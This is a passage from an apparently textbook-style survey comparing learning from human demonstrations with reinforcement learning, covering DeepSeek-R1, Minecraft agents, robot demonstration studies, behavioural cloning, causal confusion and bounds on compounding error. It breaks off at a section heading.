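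The two results are not directly comparable, though. VPT used the mouse and keyboard as a person does, including dragging items around a crafting menu. DreamerV3 chose from a short list of actions in which crafting an item was a single choice, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game. VPT's figure is also the share of games in which it made a pickaxe, while DreamerV3's is the share of trained agents that ever found a diamond, which is much easier to achieve.

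DreamerV3 also had some indirect human help. In each game, it received a point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from the first log to the diamond. Only somebody who knows Minecraft could write that list, and it breaks one very long search into a dozen shorter ones. The experiment shows that a good learner with well-placed milestones can do without demonstrations, but it is little evidence about a learner rewarded only for the diamond.

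Later work from the same line of research went back to human recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to simulate Minecraft from recordings of contractors playing it, then practised inside that simulation instead of in the game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone. Human data may be useful even to researchers who have shown they can manage without it, particularly where practice in the real environment is slow or dangerous.

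### Mathematics with and without worked solutions

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek ran a similar comparison on language models. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL on problems whose answers a program could check, and provided no worked solutions for this training. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers.

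The main test was the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition for American high-school students. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, or from about 5 problems to about 21. When it answered each problem 64 times and submitted the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how it began to reconsider its work, often after writing a word like "wait", although nobody had given it examples meant to teach this.

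But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. A reward for correct answers does not favor writing in one language, just as the reward for the simulated town did not favor keeping to one side of the road. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, whose training alternated between copying examples and RL. The training began with a few thousand readable solutions, and the reward in the RL stage that followed included a term for staying in one language. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a later stage with about 800,000 examples, which combined the best of the model's own answers with material on other subjects.

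*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, a lead of fewer than three problems over R1-Zero. A revised version of the paper puts R1-Zero at 77.9%, which would reduce the lead to less than one problem. The human examples may not account for even that lead, because R1 also had more training of other kinds. The reward term for consistent language slightly lowered the scores. On this evidence, the human examples improved readability more than mathematical skill.

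R1-Zero was only partly trained from scratch, however. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had already learned to predict the next word in text, most of it written by people. This is behavioural cloning on a vast scale, and it gave RL some correct answers to start from. A model that already gets 15.6% of problems right will produce at least one correct answer in 16 attempts at a typical problem about 93% of the time, if the attempts are independent. RL can then reinforce those correct answers. A model that began by producing random characters would hardly ever write a sentence, so RL would have almost nothing to reinforce.

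DeepSeek tested the value of a teacher more directly with smaller models. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model by large-scale RL, as it had trained R1-Zero, and another to imitate solutions written by R1. The RL-trained model scored 47.0% on the AIME, and the imitator scored 72.6%. For a weaker learner, imitating a strong teacher evidently helped more than large-scale RL, though the teacher had acquired much of its own skill through RL.

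### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data will matter less and less. They accept that imitation produces competent systems across a wide range of tasks. But they say it cannot on its own go far beyond what people know, and that the best human data in fields like mathematics and programming will soon run out.

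Silver and Sutton extend the argument to experts who judge. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is guessing how the cake will taste. If the recipe is better than it looks, the expert underrates it, and the learner never discovers that it was good. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and say that it usually limits performance. They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether somebody who eats the cake finds it tasty. People can still supply the reward if they report a result instead of predicting one.

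One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by practicing with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof shows how far practice can go, but like R1-Zero, it started from human work. Both examples are therefore stronger evidence against relying on experts alone than against using them at all.

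Writing a reward is difficult here too. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a reward for fitness. These measurements are all grounded, but a system could still improve them in ways the user would hate. Silver and Sutton recognize this problem and propose that users' feedback should adjust which measurements count and by how much. That seems sensible to me, but it brings a person's judgement back in to set the goal, so their proposal changes how the work is divided between people and practice.

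The speed of feedback also matters. AlphaProof could produce 100 million proofs because a computer checks each one quickly. A health assistant has to wait months to learn whether its advice worked, and it cannot try thousands of bad plans on one person. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems did not move from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect that agents able to use computers and other tools will make this transition.

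Published replies to Silver and Sutton vary in how much they concede. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post, agrees with the direction but objects to treating experience mainly as reward. Abbeel and Ng's helicopter supports this objection, since a failed flight is useful for what it reveals about the machine, whatever it scored. Sans, in *Entry #3*, is much more hostile and accuses Silver and Sutton of dismissing serious technical problems and using speculative language. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and RL in simulation afterwards. R1-Zero and AlphaProof fit this prediction better than they fit a clean break with human data.

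Silver is now testing the stronger position. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* says that his new company is scaling up RL with no pre-training and no human data. Sequoia is an investor, so its enthusiasm isn't evidence that the approach works. If the company produced a broadly capable system this way, that would be much better evidence than AlphaGo Zero, which learned a board game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

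### Robots trained without human demonstrations

Demonstrations have seemed hardest to avoid in robotics, because practice on real hardware is slow and objects break. *Cléo* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, December 2026) introduced a system that needs no human demonstrations of the particular task. An AI agent builds a simulated environment, generates data in it, trains a policy and repeats the cycle until the policy works on a real robot. The agent does its slow reasoning during development, and the robot runs a small policy that is fast enough to react in time. The tasks include precise handling, quick reactions and coordinating several arms.

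Cléo removes the human demonstrator, but it isn't RL from scratch. The policy that ends up on the robot didn't learn from a simulator and a score alone, because an agent designed its training and chose its data. The agent's ability to do this very probably comes from a model trained on human text and code, so human knowledge still enters, but earlier and in a more general form.

Other recent systems fall between the two extremes. *SimScale* (2026) starts from one human demonstration. An agent reduces it to a sequence of key moments, writes a program that moves a simulated robot through them, and adapts the program to objects of other shapes. The agent keeps only runs that complete the task at the human's pace, and a further method then varies the objects' positions. ENPIRE, an NVIDIA system described by The Decoder, needs a few minutes of video showing successful and failed attempts. Its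 agent uses the video to build an automatic check of success, then chooses whether to train by cloning or by RL.

Apprenticeship learning can work without human recordings or RL. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, trained a navigation system called SPOC entirely on simulated examples from an expert program that could see the simulator's map and compute the shortest route. SPOC worked in real buildings.

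### When each approach wins

A written reward is usable when the result can be checked and practice is safe and fast. RL from scratch also needs ordinary exploration to reach some success early on, as it does in board games. When these conditions hold, RL from scratch is the more promising way to find something that experts have missed.

An expert saves the most when the first success is hard to reach by trial and error, when failures cost money or hurt people, or when part of the task is to behave as people expect. The saving is largest for a weak learner with a strong teacher, as with DeepSeek's smaller models. It shrinks as simulators get faster, and the expert can hold the learner back if the learner keeps following the expert's choices after it could do better.

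Where a safe simulator exists, a simple trial can help show whether RL from scratch is practical. The trial runs a random policy, or any policy already available, for 10,000 attempts and counts the successes. A few dozen successes give RL something to learn from. If there are none, the true success rate is probably below 3 in 10,000 (by a standard statistical rule for 95% confidence), and it may be far lower. The designer can then add milestones to the reward or ask an expert for a demonstration, and the demonstration is often quicker to get right.

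## Recording demonstrations and copying them

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to use demonstrations, and it has six steps:

1. Choose an expert who does the task well and in much the same way each time.
2. Choose what to record. Each moment needs the expert's action and the information that the learner will have when it acts alone, such as camera images and the angles of a robot's joints.
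3. Record the task many times, varying whatever will vary later, such as the positions of objects.
4. Clean the recordings by removing failed attempts and stretches in which nothing happens. Keep a few recordings out of training to check the policy's predictions on them.
5. Train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation.
6. Run the policy. It receives the current situation, produces an action, and repeats.

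Many robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a *chunk*, before they take in new camera images. At 30 actions a second, a chunk of 100 lasts 3.3 seconds.

### Ways of recording an expert

Some experts leave usable records anyway, as the chip designers and the students who used the probability tutor did. These logs take little effort to collect, but they contain only what somebody decided to store. A tutoring program's log records that a student asked for a worked example, but not that the student was tired.

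A robot usually needs new recordings. The expert can control it remotely with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a second arm whose movements the robot copies. In *kinesthetic teaching*, the expert instead holds the robot's arm and moves it through the task while the motors cancel out the arm's weight.

In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm three tasks by guiding it directly, using a joystick, and making hand gestures in front of a sensor. The robot then replayed each recording, usually at least three times. The table gives the share of replays that succeeded and the average length of a demonstration.

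| Method | Peg into a bowl | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm | 88%, 17 s | 83%, 20 s | 58%, 24 s |
| Joystick | 99%, 26 s | 80%, 39 s | 53%, 65 s |
| Hand gestures | 93%, 38 s | 72%, 42 s | 49%, 75 s |

Guiding the arm was always quickest, and all the participants found it easiest. The success rates are closer together, and with eight participants some of those differences could easily be due to chance. A successful replay shows only that a recording works in the situation where it was made, not that a policy can learn from it.

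*How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared three ways of recording demonstrations: guiding the arm, using a VR controller and using a SpaceMouse, a kind of joystick. One person demonstrated each of three tasks 100 times with each method. Policies trained on the guided demonstrations were the best at opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down, but did worse at pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitiser.

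The robot failed to work the pump because a guided recording stores the arm's positions but not the commands that produce them, so the robot has to replay the positions to find those commands. This kind of robot presses on something by aiming at a point beyond the surface. The recording holds only the point the arm reached, so a replay that aims there presses too weakly. The researchers had no force sensor, so they replayed the movement a second time with a correction for the first replay's error. This worked the pump but made the recorded actions jerky and hard to learn from.

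Li and colleagues also asked 12 students to try the methods. Most preferred guiding the arm for a single task but remote control for a large dataset, because guiding is tiring and every guided recording needs a replay. A mixture may be a good compromise. With 100 demonstrations, some guided and some recorded in VR, a policy turned the glass over in 75% of tests, against 70% with guided demonstrations alone. The difference is one success in 20 tests, so mixing probably isn't much worse than guiding alone, but the result doesn't show that it's better.

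### Training a policy to predict the expert

In each recorded situation, the policy gives a probability to every action it could take. The *log loss* is large when the expert's actual choice had a low probability. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, write the total over all recorded actions as

L(π) = Σ log(1 / π(a | s))

Here a is the expert's action, s is what the policy has observed up to that moment, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to a.

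Suppose a slow car is ahead in the three-lane driving simulator, and the expert steers to the middle lane. The policy gives that action a probability of 0.2 and staying in the right lane 0.7. Its loss on this example is log(1/0.2), or about 1.61 with natural logarithms. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the expert's action more likely. If the probability rises to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. The loss grows as the policy puts more probability on other actions, and would reach 4.61 if the expert's action had a probability of only 0.01.

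The loss measures how unlikely the expert's action was according to the policy. It contains no reward and ignores the consequences of actions, so a wrong turn of the wheel counts the same on an empty road as beside a cliff. For continuous actions, such as joint angles, programmers often minimise the squared difference between the predicted action and the expert's. This is equivalent to minimising the log loss if the policy's predictions form a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess.

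Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on expert answers is the same procedure. The situation is the question plus the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the model is the policy. For example, an expert answers a question about Australia with "The capital is Canberra." After "The capital is", the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.3. If "Canberra" is one token, the loss is log(1/0.3), or about 1.20, and training raises the probability of "Canberra". The program adds up the losses for each token in the expert's answer, usually leaving out the question. When the model later answers on its own, it produces a token, adds it to the text and predicts the next.

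The smaller DeepSeek model that imitated R1's solutions was a behavioural clone in this sense. Text is easier to work with than driving because the next situation is always the old text plus one more token. Nobody has to model the road or the other traffic.

### ALVINN and the off-centre images

ALVINN was the first well-known case of driving by behavioural cloning, although its first version didn't learn from a human driver. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) describes training it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction by the program that drew it. The trained network then steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a metre per second. A hand-programmed vision system built by colleagues drove the same course twice as fast, but they had needed many months to reach comparable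 performance, while the network trained in half an hour.

Pomerleau wanted to train a network on recordings of a person driving, but saw that a good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to get back there. If the network drifts towards the edge, it is in a situation it wasn't trained on, and further mistakes become more likely. This is known as the problem of compounding error.

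A later paper by Pomerleau, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, gives the solution. While a person drove, software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres. It moved nearby parts of the picture further than distant parts to keep the perspective right. For each shifted image, it changed the driver's steering direction to one that would bring the van back on course. Each image from ordinary driving produced 15 examples, 14 of which showed the van up to 1.75 metres off course.

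Long straight roads caused another problem, because a network trained on nothing else for several minutes loses the ability to take curves. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a store of 200 examples. Each time 15 new ones arrived, they replaced the ten that the network predicted best and five chosen at random. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that weren't in its training data.

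The trick works only if a programmer can draw the missing situation and calculate the right response. That is feasible for a van slightly off centre, but much harder for a half-folded shirt or a car that has pulled out unexpectedly.

### How many demonstrations a robot needs

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) reports the tests of the robot arm mentioned earlier. The arm's parts cost a few hundred dollars. It had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, ignoring two red balls.

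One operator recorded 225 demonstrations by moving a second arm that the robot copied. Cowling kept 25 aside and arranged the rest into sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each containing all the smaller ones. Four kinds of policy then learned from each set:

- **ACT** (Action Chunking with Transformers) learns the task from scratch and predicts 100 actions at a time.
- **Diffusion Policy** also learns from scratch. It starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions.
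- **SmolVLA** is a small vision-language-action model, which combines a model trained on images and text with a part that produces actions. It had already learned from other people's robot recordings.
- **π0.5** is a much larger model of the same type, with far more earlier training on robots.

Cowling trained most versions several times with different random seeds and tested them with the balls in the same ten arrangements. The study included 1,340 scored episodes on the real arm, 1,070 of them for the main comparison. The rest tested narrower questions, such as the effect of brighter light. The table shows the number of successful episodes out of the total run on the ten arrangements.

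| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5, whole action part trained | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle starts removed | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle starts kept | 0/20 | 1/20 | 0/20 | 0/30 | 2/20 |
| π0.5, small adapters trained | 1/30 | 2/30 | 1/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

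π0.5 did far better than ACT with 12 or 25 demonstrations, as expected from its earlier training. ACT had overtaken it by 100, but that lead could be chance (p = 0.07), and ACT's lead at 200 is weaker still. Cowling also tested π0.5 in dimmer light than ACT, which may have held π0.5 back. The study is therefore good evidence for using a pretrained model when demonstrations are scarce, but only weak evidence for preferring ACT when they are plentiful.

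Recordings of the tests show that ACT, when trained on 12 demonstrations, closed its gripper in the wrong place in 47 of 60 episodes. With 25 or 50 demonstrations, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 episodes and nearly always delivered it. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball in at least 37 of 40 episodes but carried it in at most 31, so most of its remaining failures were in grasping.

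For π0.5, the choice of weights to train mattered more than the number of demonstrations. Cowling first trained small adapters amounting to 0.07% of the model's weights, and the arm succeeded in 4 of 110 episodes. Cowling then trained the whole part that produces actions, which holds 16.7% of the weights, and the arm succeeded in 130 of 200. The adapters may have learned too slowly. One adapter model trained at ten times the learning rate succeeded in 5 of 10 episodes, while the standard one failed in all ten.

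### Arms that never started

In 282 of the 1,340 episodes, the arm never started moving. The demonstrations probably caused many of these failures. Each demonstration began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved, and during that pause the correct prediction is to stay still. A policy that stays still then receives almost the same image, so it stays still again.

Diffusion Policy froze in 106 of 110 episodes when trained on the full recordings. Cowling then cut out the pauses, which made up 17.4% of all frames, and trained it again. This time it froze in 15 of 150 episodes, and nine of those 15 freezes occurred with only 12 training demonstrations. A new policy trained on the uncut recordings still froze in 9 of 10 episodes, so a change in the equipment between the tests is unlikely to explain the improvement.

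SmolVLA froze in 94 of 200 episodes, which explains the odd dip in its results after 50 demonstrations. When the arm did start, it succeeded 66% of the time with 50 demonstrations, 61% with 100 and 71% with 200. Cowling didn't retrain SmolVLA without the pauses, so they are only the likely cause of the freezing.

It is less clear why the other two policies, ACT and π0.5, never froze. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the usual pause, so early in a demonstration they are trained only to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, and most of its targets include the first movement. This difference could explain why ACT never froze, but not why π0.5 didn't, since it predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA. Whatever the cause, cutting the pauses takes little effort and is worth doing by default.

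### More data or less training

Cowling trained each policy for a fixed number of steps, however many demonstrations it had. A policy with 12 demonstrations therefore trained on each frame about 17 times as often as one with 200. ACT made about 130 passes through its data with 12 demonstrations and 8 with 200, while π0.5 made 31 and 2.

The flat results for π0.5 after 25 demonstrations and for ACT after 100 could thus reflect either a real limit or too little training. This problem doesn't undermine the large lead of π0.5 with few demonstrations, because all the policies saw each frame most often there. It also doesn't undermine the effect of cutting the pauses. Cowling plans to repeat the study with the same number of passes through the data at every dataset size to distinguish between the two explanations.

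The scores are also noisy. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice, the number of successes out of ten changed by two on average, so one ten-episode test can't distinguish two similar policies. The study also covers just one task, one arm and one operator. A hundred demonstrations is therefore only a reasonable first guess for a simple task on a similar arm.

### Cues that only accompany the action

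More recordings do not help if they all contain the same misleading cue. Suppose a camera in a car films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can predict the driver's braking very well from the light alone. When that policy drives the car, it will fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking begins. This example is from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine.

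Their original experiment used five simple tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. For each task, they trained two policies with the same network design on the same demonstrations. One received the normal observations, and the other also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. The policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted the expert's moves in held-out demonstrations more accurately but played the game worse.

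A policy can easily learn to repeat the previous action because people rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next. A driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light makes 300 recorded decisions, and only the last is to pull away. A policy that always keeps a stopped car stopped gets 299 of them right but never leaves the light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the general tendency to repeat the previous action the copycat problem.

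The same pattern appears in realistic driving. De Haan and colleagues cite simulator tests by Wang and colleagues that compared a policy given the car's recent path with one without it. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better, but when it drove the car, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did. It also needed an average of 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

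The sign of this fault is a policy that predicts held-out demonstrations well but performs badly when it runs. Held-out demonstrations can't expose it because the dashboard light is on whenever the expert brakes in them, too. A better check is to change the suspected cue by hand, for instance by covering the dashboard, and see whether the policy's actions change when they shouldn't.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues first train one network with random parts of its input blanked out, so that it can act on any subset. They then run the network on different subsets in the environment and use the total reward from each run to work out which inputs help. On the hill and hopping tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of runs. But the method needs a reward and safe practice, and it works best when each input has a separate meaning. Asking the expert about selected situations can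 replace the practice, although this failed on the Atari games.

Other fixes are more specialised. In 1989, Pomerleau gave ALVINN random values for the previous road brightness early in training, because the network would otherwise have copied the previous value as its estimate of the present one. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the demonstrator was looking to direct a policy towards the relevant parts of an image. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl in the demonstrations, so that a robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. Moving the bowl between demonstrations would be the easiest fix, but someone would have to notice the pattern while recording them.

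The problem remains unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases, including general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It finds that each case has needed either its own fix or the general but burdensome one of continuing to ask the expert for corrections.

### What the expert knows and the learner cannot see

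A recording can also leave out information the expert used. Suppose a driver hears a siren and pulls over, but the recording holds only camera images, which show an empty road. A policy trained on such data can at best pull over at random, about as often as the driver did. Something similar may happen when a person looks up a date before writing an answer used to train a language model. The model then learns to give a date whether or not it has any basis for one.

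This fault shows up as different actions in situations that look the same. The prediction error levels off at a high value. If the network is large enough to memorise the recordings, the error stays high only on held-out ones. The usual remedies are to record the missing information or to limit the expert to what the learner will see. For example, a robot's operator can work from the robot's cameras instead of standing beside it.

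Zisselman and colleagues hid information from the expert that the learner had. Operators used a robot arm to push differently shaped pegs into matching holes. Some saw the normal camera images, and others saw images in which software had masked the hole's shape. The recordings kept the full images in both cases. Operators who could see the shape put the peg straight in, while those who couldn't had to try different angles until it fitted.

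After training on a square and a star, the policies were tested on a plus and an ellipse. The policy that had copied "blindfolded" operators succeeded in 100% of attempts with the plus and 96% with the ellipse, compared with 20% and 17% for the policy that had copied fully informed operators. Trying different angles works for any peg, but the direct movement depends on recognising the shape, which a policy can't learn from only two examples.

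Their theory supports this. Part of the bound on the policy's error grows with √(I/m), where I measures how much information about the particular task the expert uses and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting I to a quarter reduces this part as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. But the experts must still be able to do the task. When the researchers blurred the operators' view with heavy random noise instead of a mask, the operators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the resulting policy was poor even on the shapes it had trained on. The policy also needs a memory to search in this way, which brings back the risk of copying its own last action.

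An expert who knows more than the learner can still be useful, as the map-reading program that taught SPOC was.

### Experts who do the task differently

Two good drivers may pass the same obstacle on opposite sides. If half the demonstrations go left and half go right, a policy trained to minimise the squared error predicts the average and drives into the obstacle. A policy trained with the log loss can give each side a probability of 0.5, but if it chooses again ten times a second, it may waver until it is too late to pass on either side. Predicting chunks of actions helps, because the policy then keeps to its choice for a second or more.

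Disagreement between experts can look like missing information, since in both cases similar situations lead to different actions. Sorting the recordings by expert helps to tell the two apart. If each expert is consistent but the combined data are not, the experts have different methods. If even one careful expert's actions vary for no visible reason, the recordings probably lack information the expert used.

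Li and colleagues measured consistency directly. For each moment in a recording, they found the moments with the most similar arm positions, averaged the actions taken there, and calculated how far the recorded action was from that average. Guided demonstrations were the most consistent, except on the sanitiser pump, where the corrected replays were erratic. A hundred nearly identical demonstrations would be consistent but cover very few situations, so it is better to vary the starting positions and keep the method the same. When the experts can't agree on a method, labelling each demonstration with the expert who gave it lets the policy learn each style separately. Another option is to rank the demonstrations by quality.

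### Learning from video of human hands

Videos of people working are far more plentiful than robot recordings, but they contain no robot commands. OpenAI faced an easier version of this problem with its Minecraft agent, because the players in the videos used the same keys and mouse as the agent. A robot hand's fingers differ from a person's in length and joints, so a robot that copied a person's finger angles would often miss the object or drop it.

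For *EgoDex* (2025), Hoque, Huang and colleagues at Apple used headsets that tracked every finger joint to record 829 hours of people doing 194 table-top tasks, such as tying shoelaces and folding laundry. The recordings give the position of the hand, but not the commands that would make a robot do the same job.

*Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary video of a person's hand moving an object. The program reconstructs the hand and the object in three dimensions and tracks both from frame to frame. It then searches in a physics simulator for robot hand movements that carry the object along the same path. The robot can grip the object differently from the person, as long as the object moves correctly.

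Reconstructions from video are often slightly wrong, and a hand that starts a few centimetres from the object never picks it up. The program therefore holds the simulated object still for a moment while the robot hand finds a grip. It also pushes the object at random to rule out weak grips, and penalises the hand for not touching the object when the person was holding it. On 655 reconstructed clips, the best earlier method succeeded in 25% of cases and the new one in 71%. Most of the gain came from the pause, which alone raised success to 66%. Success means that the object stayed, on average, within 10 centimetres and about 29 degrees of its path in the video, which would be too loose for precise tasks.

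Even so, most video is unusable. Paliwal and colleagues checked 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection already filtered for hands touching objects. Only 187 showed a meaningful interaction, and 83, or about 4%, were good enough to reconstruct. The method also assumes rigid objects, which excludes laundry, and it ignores the rest of the scene, so it can't account for obstacles.

After lining up the starting positions by hand, the researchers ran ten of the resulting movements, including whisking, pouring and hammering, on real robot hands. The runs show that ordinary video can supply usable demonstrations for a robot whose body differs from the demonstrator's. But the robot hands only replayed fixed movements, so a policy would still have to learn from the demonstrations to handle a bowl in a new place.

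## Why copied behaviour drifts and how corrections repair it

Compounding error can affect any cloned policy, because each action the policy takes helps determine the situation it faces next. Pomerleau foresaw this problem for a van drifting off course. Researchers have since worked out how fast the errors can grow, and most remedies involve showing the learner how an expert recovers.

### How slips add up

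Suppose a cloned driver slips off the road with probability 0.0001 at each step and never gets back, so it loses the step of the slip and every later one. The chance that it has slipped by step t is 1 − 0.9999ᵗ. Adding up these chances gives the average number of lost steps in a drive of T steps:

L(T) = (1 − 0.9999) + (1 − 0.9999²) + … + (1 − 0.9999ᵀ)

A drive of 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds in Abbeel and Ng's simulator, loses about 48 steps on average. A drive of 2,000 steps loses about 187. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because the longer drive is almost twice as likely to include a slip (18% against 9.5%), and a slip ruins about twice as many steps on average.

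If the driver slips just as often but gets back on the road at once, he loses one step per slip. The average losses are then 0.1 and 0.2 steps, and recovery accounts for nearly all of the difference from the earlier case.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a cloned policy's extra cost grows at most with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

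J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the average total cost of a run of T steps, π is the learner's policy and π* is the expert's. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert reaches. The bound holds if no single step costs more than 1. It covers the worst case because it must hold whatever the learner does after a mistake.

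With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 100 lost steps, about twice the 48 in the example. The bound is higher because ε is an average over the whole run, so it has to allow for a learner that makes all its mistakes on the first step, where each one ruins the entire drive. If the error rate is at most ε at every step, the bound falls to about 50.

The bound is tight, so some tasks produce losses of this size. Many others produce smaller losses, as in driving, where a car with good steering tends to straighten up by itself.

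### When longer demonstrations offset the growth

The calculation above assumes the slip rate stays constant as the drive gets longer. But longer demonstrations also contain more examples to learn from. If the same network weights choose the action at every step, doubling the length of the recordings can halve the slip rate. The driver in the example would then slip with probability 0.00005 and lose about 97 of 2,000 steps, which is twice the loss on the shorter drive instead of four times.

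Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning with the log loss can achieve this. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, their guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is total reward instead of cost, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. With a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learner loses at most 14% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000. If every step can earn a point, R grows with the horizon, and the loss grows only in proportion.

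The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. If the learner and the expert start in the same situation and face the same random events, their runs are identical until they first disagree. The chance of any disagreement is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert is choosing the actions, and the learner does as well as the expert on any run without one. The log loss fits this argument because its total over a recording measures how probable the policy makes the entire recording.

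The guarantee depends mainly on three conditions: the learner's possible policies include the expert's, the steps share their parameters, and the expert is consistent. If each step has its own policy, longer recordings don't provide more examples for any one step, and the quadratic growth returns. It can also return when the expert's choices vary at random. The conditions roughly held in experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. With the total reward scaled to a fixed range, the imitator's shortfall in those experiments did not grow with the horizon.

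Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better on every task, even if all mistakes are easy to repair. This weakens the usual argument for interactive training, though they still expect it to help in practice, partly because real learners often can't represent the expert's policy. A small network may be too simple to copy a person, and a policy that sees only camera images can't copy a driver who pulls over for a siren. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case for interactive learners, including which situations they should start practice runs from.

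### When errors grow exponentially

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved a much more pessimistic result for actions that vary continuously, such as steering angles and motor commands. They considered machines in which the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when the machine is left alone and when the expert controls it. Even with this stability, for some tasks a smooth, deterministic learner's error in operation is at least 1.05ᴴ times its error on the expert's data, up to a constant and a ceiling, where H is the horizon in steps. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

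The proof uses two machines that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two measurements, and the expert keeps the first at zero in the relevant demonstrations, so the learner has no example of how to correct an offset in it. Both machines would settle if left alone, but copying the expert's handling of the second measurement can remove the interaction that kept one of them steady.

With one choice of numbers, an offset in machine A then grows to 1.4 times its size at each step, while in machine B it changes sign and shrinks to 0.9 times its size. If a learner subtracts half the offset at each step, the offset in A shrinks, but the offset in B grows by 40% a step. The best compromise is to subtract a quarter, which makes the offset grow by 15% a step in both machines. At that rate, an error of one millimetre grows to more than a metre after 50 steps.

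Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a simulated machine of this kind. During training, the policies' error on held-out demonstrations fell, but they performed worse when controlling the machine. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the machine returned to rest by itself.

Some machines, such as helicopters, are unstable unless the expert keeps correcting them. For these, the factor can be 2ᴴ after H steps, or about a million after 20. No method that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid this on every such task.

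### Why the results are compatible

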